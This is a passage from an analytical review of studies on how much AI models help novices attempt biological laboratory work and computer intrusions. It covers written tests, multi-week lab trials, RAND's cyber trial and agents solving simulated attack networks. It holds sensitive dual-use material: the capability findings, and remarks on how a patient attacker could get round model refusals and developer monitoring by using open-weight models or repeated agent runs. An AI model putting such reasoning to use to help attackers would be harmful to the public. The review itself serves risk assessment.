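### Ten people who switched between AI and no AI

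Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered all the knowledge questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Based on the published task counts, they gave about 390 answers, an average of 39 each.

Using the same people in both conditions keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison, and alternating between conditions spreads the effects of general practice evenly. But what people learn in one condition can carry over to the other. Someone who learns a concept from a chatbot on Monday can use it without the chatbot on Tuesday, which would raise the control score and make the trial understate uplift. A person who gets used to asking a chatbot may instead search less carefully without one, which would make the trial overstate uplift. Each task with AI is also practice in using AI, so later scores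 in that condition may be higher than a first-time user could achieve.

The ten scored only 0.051 on the virology test without AI, so anything they had learned from chatbots helped them little on that test. This is only weak evidence that occasional use over weeks teaches little by itself, because the participants were answering unrelated questions for an hourly wage and, unlike an attacker, had no reason to study virology. Comparing each person's unaided answers from the first and last weeks would give a better estimate of how much they retained.

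### People who did worse than the AI alone

AI models working alone often outscored the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. On another set of practical biology questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Many participants could therefore have done better by copying a model's answer. Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

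If months of practice teach an attacker when to trust a model, short trials understate later uplift. The gap between the scores of assisted novices and the model alone, which was 24 percentage points on the molecular biology test, is a rough estimate of how much. This estimate holds only for tasks like test questions, which contain everything the model needs and have a fixed correct answer. In a long project, a person must decide what to ask and recognise when the answer doesn't fit the situation, and someone who has learned to copy answers may be less able to do either.

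Novices with AI scored 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, and the researchers ended that part of the trial early.

### What happened when everyone had the key paper

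The longest task in the trial took up to 13 hours, with two hours of reading followed by six parts in a fixed order. The researchers gave all participants the published paper that described the method behind the task. This task was the only one of the eight test sets on which AI users did not score higher than the control group. They scored 0.534 and the control group scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

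Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading comprehension exercise. If so, much of the AI advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. RAND's top-scoring team did well through careful reading, which is consistent with this explanation.

But the trial didn't test that explanation, because nobody attempted the same task without the paper. It was also the longest task, so the advantage might have faded because people had more time. Only 15 people took part, and the average combines opposite results, with AI users doing better on one part of the task and the control group on three. The researchers also accidentally left one requirement out of the instructions, which makes it harder to compare people with models working alone but affected both groups of people equally. Giving the paper to a random half of each group would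 show whether it explains the result.

A trial that gives participants the key paper better represents an attacker with months if a patient person would eventually find that paper without AI. In that case, a trial that lets AI find it first overstates later uplift. But if the person would not recognise the paper among hundreds of others, supplying it leaves out AI help that would still matter after a year.

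Other framing choices have similarly uncertain effects. Amazon and Nemesys chose the weapon and target for participants, showed them a sample plan and gave each a facilitator. Participants therefore avoided early decisions that might have stopped them, and the trial could not measure any help AI would have given with those decisions. RAND barred its teams from using printed sources or anything not in English. If AI could have summarised that material from its training, the ban put the teams without AI at a disadvantage.

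The difficulty of a task also affects how much uplift a trial finds. On one of the computer tasks in the Scale AI–SecureBio trial, both groups scored zero. On another, people with AI averaged 0.778 and people without it averaged 0.167. A developer who ran only one of these tasks could therefore report either no uplift or a great deal, depending on the task, even with the same models and type of participant.

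### What a grade on a plan leaves out

Amazon and Nemesys told their graders that participants had worked under pressure, whereas a real attacker "might have weeks or months to prepare a plan". Graders were not to penalise brief notes if they were fairly sure that the author could have supplied the detail with more time, but they had to lower the score if a crucial step was missing.

This rule corrects for the short deadline by having graders guess what longer work would have produced. Graders can tell from a brief note whether an idea is sound, but they can hardly tell whether the writer understands it. The rule may also reduce measured uplift. OpenAI found that people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant detail, perhaps because people who search the web don't write down everything they find. If so, credit for unwritten detail would go mostly to the control group,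 which would make the comparison fairer only if those people knew what they left out.

The experts' estimates also varied widely. For the biological plans involving AI, technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, and operational experts put it at 25%. No one can check either figure, because researchers cannot allow anyone to carry out the plans.

The grade on a written plan also doesn't measure whether the writer could fix a step that fails. Two people can get the same grade although one copied every step from a model and the other understands why each step is there. If a step fails, the second person may be able to work out what went wrong. The first can ask the model again, but that will help only if they can describe the problem accurately. For someone with months to work, the ability to recover from failures could matter more than the quality of the original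 plan.

Some written tests measure part of a novice's ability to troubleshoot experiments. In the Scale AI–SecureBio trial, people answering virology questions had to find the fault in an experiment, and novices with AI scored more than five times as high as novices without it. But the questions already described the experiment and the signs of the fault. In a laboratory, a novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong.

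## Laboratory trials lasting from days to eight weeks

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps novices at a laboratory bench, and most of them tested only a handful of people. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees to carry out a common procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, and the other five could use only the internet.

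On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The lead may have shrunk because AI mainly helped beginners avoid mistakes that they could also learn to avoid through trial and error. But it shrank by only one person, and an expert had advised people before their second attempt. A chemical test later confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

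Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports a second pilot, which had eight participants. If they were split evenly, even a result in which all four people with AI succeeded and only one of the four without it did would be weak evidence, because chance would produce a lead that large 7% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also reports laboratory work. Hong and colleagues list all three among studies that had ten participants or fewer, ran for a short time, or both. That description is too vague for the Institute's findings to help show how uplift changes with study length.

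### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong and colleagues' own trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, was far larger and longer. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a plain-language summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that organised the trial.

The 153 participants had hardly any laboratory experience, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so as a group they were less new to biology than to lab work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions, held five days a week.

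The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, no teacher, and no equipment training beyond safety. They had unlimited attempts but could not study outside the sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

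Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) reached the endpoint, which was success at cell culture, cloning and virus production. The table compares these results with the rates the researchers had assumed, based on pilot simulations, when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Task | Assumed without AI | Assumed with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
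| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cloning and virus production were much harder than the researchers had assumed. AI helped most with cell culture and least with cloning, the opposite of what they had expected. Cell culture depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, while part of cloning is desk work.

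### What the result rules out

Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of people would reach the endpoint without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were far too high, but whether the trial contradicts the predicted uplift depends on how that uplift is expressed.

The forecasts imply a gap of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the observed gap runs from about 10 points in the control group's favour to 7 points in the AI group's, so a true gain of 15 points is very unlikely. The forecasts also imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which falls within the observed ratio's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI doubling people's chances, since doubling a small chance produces only a small gap in percentage points.

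With so few completions, the trial had little statistical power. Given the control group's success rate, it had a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of reaching the endpoint, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The published rates imply, for example, that 14 people with AI and 9 without it produced the virus. Only 4 of the 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of the 9.

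A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result. This is reasonable for mid-2025 models, because the trial would very probably have detected the effect if those models had enabled 15 more novices in every 100 to complete the sequence within eight weeks.

### Progress short of the endpoint

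The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI, gave a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who completed nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant. Excluding the other participants probably did not bias this comparison much, because 64 people remained in each group. However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

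People with AI also finished cell culture about six days earlier on average. This average includes people who never finished, as if they had taken the whole trial, which narrows the gap between the groups. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model is right, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is only suggestive evidence of a benefit. The upper limit is more useful, since it means AI is unlikely to triple the chance of success at a typical task.

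The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, though Active Site's summary counts 16 out of 17. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The step results are not independent, because more people with AI started each task, and someone who never starts a task can't complete any of its steps. Even so, the step counts show a modest advantage for the AI group that nine completions were too few to show.

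An attacker with months to work would care whether this lead eventually produces more completions. Hong and colleagues suggest that it could, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish. The cloning task is a reason for caution, because the AI group was ahead on every step except the last, where fewer of its members succeeded than in the comparison group.

### How much time people really had

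Participants in the eight-week trial had much less than eight weeks for some tasks. They could not begin virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Half of the control group had not done so by day 45, which left them at most about eight days. In the AI group, half had not done so by day 31, which left them at most about 22 days.

This head start may explain part of the AI group's lead in virus production. If so, a longer trial could have narrowed the gap by giving slower participants without AI as much time for the task as the AI group had. The eight-week result would then overstate the later uplift.

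Cloning did not depend on cell culture, and participants had about 44 days for it. AI users were no more likely to finish it than participants without AI, so a late start can't explain the lack of uplift on that task.

Participants could make unlimited attempts, but those who succeeded at each of the three later tasks needed a median of two attempts in both groups. The trial therefore offers little evidence about people who succeed only after many failures, as a persistent attacker might.

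A null result after 156 hours seems to count against the simple claim that longer studies reveal more uplift. In the written tests described above, novices with AI got several times as many answers right within hours. In the laboratory, people had far longer, but AI did not measurably raise the share who completed the sequence. The two kinds of trial differ in more than length, so the comparison does not show that uplift falls with time, only that a long trial can find much less uplift than a short one if the work is different.

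The ban on self-study makes this result weaker evidence about attackers. An attacker could spend evenings reading about the day's failures and asking a model to explain them. A year of full-time work would also give an attacker about twelve times as many hours as these participants had. Because the ban applied to both groups, it could have distorted the result in either direction, depending on whether people learn more from studying in the evenings with a chatbot or a textbook.

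METR says such a trial could underestimate real effects both because participants are inexperienced with AI and because other developers could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. An attacker could benefit from those tools by waiting. METR also says nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind underestimate or overestimate AI's effects outside the laboratory.

There were also too few completions to distinguish an AI that never helps from one that helps a great deal by the end of a year. The same was true at week 8 of the learning model above.

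### What participants learned about the models

Like most uplift trials, this one did not test whether participants retained any skill, but its records of how they used the models offer some indirect evidence about learning.

AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for a useful comparison. When use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely people differ), the odds of success were 1.39 times as high. The confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit or a moderate harm remains possible. People also chose how much to use AI, so if those who were stuck asked more questions, this comparison would understate any benefit.

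Experience with AI before the trial did not appear to help either. In the AI group, people who reported more of it had slightly lower odds of success at cell culture (odds ratio 0.78, confidence interval 0.46 to 1.31). This is weak evidence that a few months of practice with chatbots would not greatly improve the results. But using a chatbot for essays or email may be poor preparation for asking it about a failed experiment.

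A test of non-verbal reasoning was a better predictor. Across both groups, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success at cell culture. Access to AI multiplied those odds by about 1.8, so a novice without AI who scored one standard deviation above average had roughly the same chance of success as an average-scoring novice with AI.

About 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model spot a fault. The count excludes uploads to Claude, because the researchers could not export those records, so the true share may be lower. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

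Between weeks 2 and 8, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

People who lose some trust in a model can learn to use it better. Someone who wasted a week on bad advice may check the next answer more carefully, or they may stop asking questions that the model could answer well. Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether participants rejected a larger share of the wrong advice in week 8 than in week 2, while still accepting good advice.

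Both groups cited YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach skills such as clean handling better than text does. The ranking somewhat understates AI's role, because AI users split their votes among several models while YouTube had no close rival. Still, the control group could use YouTube, and so could most attackers. If video already teaches much of the manual skill, an AI model that communicates mainly through text has less to add.

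### Why so few people succeeded at cloning

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They looked at the part of cloning done at a desk, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them before starting the laboratory work.

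In the original data, 56 of the 77 AI users had requested the right pieces, but only 12 succeeded. This made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, so Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

| Outcome for AI users | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
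| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable approach but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Nearly twice as many people failed with an unworkable approach as with a workable one. The original paper had already reported that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. It also found that AI users made their first requests sooner than the control group, but the two groups made correct requests at similar rates.

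The reanalysis makes a persuasive case that many people were carrying out a plan that could not succeed. The exact split between bad plans and poor technique is less certain. Someone who first chose the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having a bad plan. The people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right plan.

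The counts of 29 and 12 also cover only the AI group, but measuring uplift requires comparing the two groups. In the control group, 14 people succeeded at cloning. If people in that group also had a 41% chance of success once they had a workable approach, about 34 of them would have had one, compared with 29 AI users. In that case, the models would not have helped people choose an approach and might have slightly hindered them. To test this, researchers would need to recode the control group's notebooks in the same way, because requests that contained the right pieces among several wrong ones could have made the original count inaccurate in either group.

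Over months of work, poor technique usually improves with practice, but a bad plan fails every time until the person realises it is wrong. Although participants could have their products analysed within a day, 31 AI users still had an unworkable approach in their last attempt. More time would help them only if they learned to interpret those results or found better advice.

A better model could remove this obstacle without the user learning anything. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. If all 60 AI users who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose an unworkable approach may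 also have been less skilled at lab work.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, reached participants only two weeks before the eight-week trial ended. The trial therefore measured models that are now more than a year old, and better advice on paper from newer models is not yet evidence that more novices would succeed in the laboratory.

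### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

The result is now part of a longer dispute about tacit knowledge. Some argue that novices failed because laboratory work requires know-how that a chatbot can't convey, while others blame bad advice from the models of 2025.

Scientists at SecureBio made the case against a strong tacit-knowledge barrier in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They give these estimates:

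| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers weak protection. They point to widely available training material and to the many students and hobbyists who learn laboratory work. Their examples include the 7,500 students who enter an international biology competition each year and the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022.

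These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but they are weak evidence of how quickly someone could learn alone, because most of those people had teachers and degrees take years. The eight-week trial is better evidence. In the control group, which had neither AI nor a teacher, 78% mastered the measuring task and 55% succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues say the cell culture rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that novices need a mentor for such work, but it was close to the 53% they had assumed when planning the trial.

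The same trial also gives evidence that the barrier is real. Only 12% of the control group produced the virus and 18% succeeded at cloning, even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Of the 29 AI users with a workable approach to cloning, 17 still failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main obstacle for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge.

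AI advice can also be hard to apply to a particular laboratory. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could process video and sound. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, though users then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

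Strong test results are also inconclusive. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the eight-week trial, outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such tests leave out hands-on skill, a gap for which Hong and colleagues cite Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025).

Someone who defends the barrier can accept most of SecureBio's table and still disagree about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues describe expert judgment as a legitimate barrier that often takes years of practice and mentoring to overcome. Over a long project, a novice has many chances to run into a failure that no manual describes. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book that Jia and colleagues cite, uses past weapons programmes to argue that such expertise is hard to acquire and transfer. So the disagreement is mainly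 about whether a dangerous result requires expert judgment or only competent execution, and a trial with separate, simplified tasks can't resolve it.

In the trial, AI produced the clearest gain in cell culture, which counts against the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument. If hands-on skill were the only thing AI could not supply, AI should have helped least with cell culture and most with the desk work in cloning. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA to use for cloning. Part of the contrast may be chance, because far more people succeeded at cell culture, which made a difference easier to detect there.

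SecureBio's argument also implies that AI uplift on basic skills would shrink over months, even as the person learning them became more dangerous. If novices can learn these skills in weeks, someone with months can learn them without AI. AI would make a lasting difference mainly if it helped people choose a workable plan, adapt it or diagnose unfamiliar failures. An eight-week trial can test whether AI helps with choosing a plan, but it would probably miss most of the benefit for adaptation and diagnosis, because few novices get far enough in that time to need them.

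## A trial of computer intrusion tasks

Researchers can let people carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated network, which they could never do with a biological attack. Intrusion also takes little manual skill, so a text-based chatbot should be better at teaching it than at teaching laboratory work.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND sorted participants into skill tiers, from novices to "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants attempted three "attack chains", each a series of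 questions leading to a complete simulated attack. The chains covered network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities.

The trial ran for five months, but each person worked for only hours. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the trial, gives the time for the harder challenges as eight hours. Even if each of the three challenges had its own eight hours, the total would be 24, compared with 156 in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. RAND does not state in its summaries how many attempts people had or whether they could study between sessions. If they could, a few evenings of reading might have doubled the time a person spent learning.

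### Few people finished the harder challenges

Nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Some of these people may only have needed more time, so the failures reveal little about what months of work would add. The easiest challenge produced more useful results:

| Effect of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest challenge | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
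| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

RAND describes its estimates of uplift in completing whole challenges as generally not statistically significant, and the differences in speed were not significant either.

By a rough calculation, the 18-point gain is compatible with no uplift and with a great deal of it. If half of the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest challenge, there were about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. If 30% of the novices without AI finished it and 48% of those with AI did, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3 points worse with AI to 39 points better. A trial of that size would detect a true gain of 18 points less than 40% of the time.

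The evidence that novices gain more than technical participants is weaker still. On the same assumptions, the interval for the 13-point gap between their gains would run from 17 points in the technical participants' favour to 43 points in the novices' favour. The gap may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker people most, as RAND suggests, or technical participants may have had little room to improve on an easy challenge. If 80% of them could finish without AI, no model could have added more than 20 points.

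The speed figures cover only people who finished, so a deadline distorts the comparison. Suppose a task takes an average of ten hours without AI and five with it, and finishing times vary like those for a single step in the learning model above. If everyone has to stop after eight hours, those who finish will have averaged 3.5 hours without AI and 3.0 with it. The deadline excludes more of the slow people from the group without AI, so a true doubling of speed would look like a gain of about 17%. If the 2.2-fold speed-up in RAND's trial is more than chance, the real speed-up could therefore be larger. It could also be smaller, if the novices who finished with AI were more able than those who finished without it.

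### Onboarding and execution

For novices, AI helped most with the first questions of each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would help at every step.

The distinction between onboarding and execution uplift matters for an attacker who has months to learn. Someone who only needs help getting started could probably manage it in a few weeks with videos and manuals, so onboarding uplift would fade as the unaided person caught up, like the head start in the learning model. But if most unaided beginners give up for good on the first evening, the same early help makes a lasting difference to how many people become capable. Execution uplift would stay useful unless the attacker became skilled enough to do without it.

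It is less clear that the participants learned anything, because the same pattern can appear without learning. In an invented example with three questions, AI raises the pass rate on the first question from 45% to 81% by supplying the answer, but doesn't help with the other two. Everyone who reaches a later question has a 70% chance of passing it.

| Share of all participants who passed | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
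|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 45% | 81% | 36 points |
| Second question | 32% | 57% | 25 points |
| Third question | 22% | 40% | 18 points |

The AI group's lead is largest at the start. The group still finishes 18 points ahead, simply because more of its members got to try the later questions. Uplift would also look concentrated at the start if the later questions were too hard for everyone, and the results on the harder challenges suggest that some were.

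Comparing pass rates only among people who reached each question can mislead if participants differ in ability. In the example, these rates are equal in both groups, which correctly indicates that AI had no effect after the first question. But in a real trial, the extra people whom AI gets past the first question are likely to be weaker. If they had only a 50% chance of passing the second question, the AI group's pass rate on it would be 61%, compared with 70% in the control group. AI would seem to have made people worse at the second question even though it had no effect there.

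A cleaner test would give some participants AI for the first question only, give others just the answer to that question, and have both groups continue without AI. If the AI group then did better, they had learned something beyond the answer. Recording how long each person kept trying would show how much of the remaining lead came from persistence. RAND advises companies to prepare for more determined attackers, but in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people skipped fewer problems only while they had AI.

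Refusals also slowed the AI group. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, about 16 people, had to follow up three or more times. Losing an hour this way would be a serious handicap in an eight-hour task but a minor delay for someone with months, unless the refusals continued or the company closed their account.

### What a second test would have shown

RAND could have separated assisted performance from retained skill by ending with a new challenge of similar difficulty that everyone attempted without AI. Higher scores among the former AI users would mean they had learned more than the control group did in the same hours of unaided work. Lower scores would mean they had probably relied on the AI instead of learning, and equal scores would mean they had got further with AI without learning any less.

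A second challenge several weeks later would have tested whether any skill lasted. It would also have tested the motivational part of onboarding, since people whom AI had encouraged should be more likely to have kept practising. For the second challenge, RAND could have given AI to a random half of each original group. Comparing experienced AI users with first-time ones would show how much practice with a model improves results, an advantage an attacker would build up over months. But splitting 157 people four ways leaves only about 39 in each group, so such a trial would have to be several times larger to detect moderate effects.

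The security study closest to such a retest is about defence. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people identify fraudulent emails and 24 people detect intrusions. Participants made fewer errors when they worked with a language model, and the researchers observed a learning effect when participants moved on to working alone. The researchers take this as a sign that models can support long-term skill development, but a single session cannot establish that, and people also get better at spotting fraudulent emails simply through practice. Judging whether an email is genuine is a much narrower skill than planning an intrusion and recovering when it fails.

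### Other studies of AI and intrusion skill

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller controlled study, counted steps instead of completed attacks and found a statistically significant gain. A "script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who depends on code written by others. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, each divided into steps that experts had checked for feasibility. Novices with code assistance got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they were ahead on seven of the eight tasks.

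This result is stronger evidence of some uplift than RAND's headline results, though the trial had only about a quarter as many participants. It is consistent with RAND's results because completing an extra step often won't be enough to finish a long attack. It isn't evidence of learning, since working code can get a person past a step they don't understand.

Hacking competitions have more participants but allow weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on an event with 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents (models that act largely by themselves) under human supervision. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't.

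The AI teams' advantage was smaller at higher skill levels. They solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall but at 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team beat the best AI team. RAND's figures of 18 and 5 points suggest the same pattern. If beginners who studied for months came to resemble the stronger teams, the uplift on a given challenge would shrink as they learned, and a trial of beginners would overstate their later uplift. However, this inference rests on a comparison of different people at one time, and a skilled person may use AI to attempt harder tasks rather than to do the same tasks faster.

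Studies of how beginners use AI suggest an effect in the other direction. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live competition in which experts gave the AI detailed technical requests, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks. A few months of study should help a novice write better requests, and a short trial would miss that improvement. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a small study of a novice learner, found that the AI's structured orientation made it easier to begin. That orientation resembles RAND's onboarding, but the study has so little data that it only makes the idea more plausible.

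### Giving the work to an agent

All of this assumes that the person does the work and the AI helps. RAND's participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to understand the advice, apply it and tell the model what happened. An agent can do most of that itself, and its user may not need to learn the skill.

Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2026 models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had finished in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The whole exercise cost less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze.

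For these tasks, the trial badly understated what a novice could achieve a few months later, because of newer AI agents rather than any learning by the novice. A person who spent those months studying with a 2025 chatbot might well have ended up less capable than one who waited until April 2026 and installed an agent.

The comparison has weaknesses. RAND changed both the model and the way of using it at once, so the retest can't separate their effects. The people in charge were researchers who already knew the challenges. RAND only inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, and novices might not notice a frozen process or know when to restart it. In at least one case, a model also built on another model's progress on the target, which saved time and money. Even so, the gap between almost universal failure in eight hours and success in one hour is too large for these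 problems to explain.

AISI has tested agents on longer simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges. The easiest of the three below, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The results from May come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

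| Simulated network | Results published | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

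The Zero Energy counts exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its designers planted no attack route. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run, which had no human help, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

An attacker who delegates the work to a model still benefits from having months, but mainly because they allow more attempts. If GPT-5.5 has a 30% chance of completing The Last Ones on each run, ten independent runs would give a 97% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. Repetition doesn't help when the model lacks the ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggest. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

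### What the user would still have to do

AISI did not measure how much these models would help a human attacker, and the tests left out several obstacles an attacker would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running on the Zero Energy network, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

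Safeguards may be a weaker obstacle for a patient attacker than for someone in an eight-hour trial. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that such models matched the closed models of four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks. They were further behind on simulated networks, where long sequences of steps matter more. An attacker who waits could therefore gain much of the ability that safeguards now restrict, though defenders would also have had that time to fix the weaknesses that newer models find.

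Human skill remains valuable where the agent fails or the task isn't fully specified. AISI thinks a person steering the agent could improve its results. An attacker also has to gain a first foothold in the network and avoid or outpace its defenders, and months of learning could help with both. But people who delegate to the agent may not acquire that skill. Hack The Box, the training company behind the competition with 958 human teams, warns that entry-level AI users can show higher output "without genuine skill development". This is a vendor's opinion, not a measurement, but it identifies a real problem for uplift trials. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) points out that final answers alone don't show whether success came from the model or from the person steering it.

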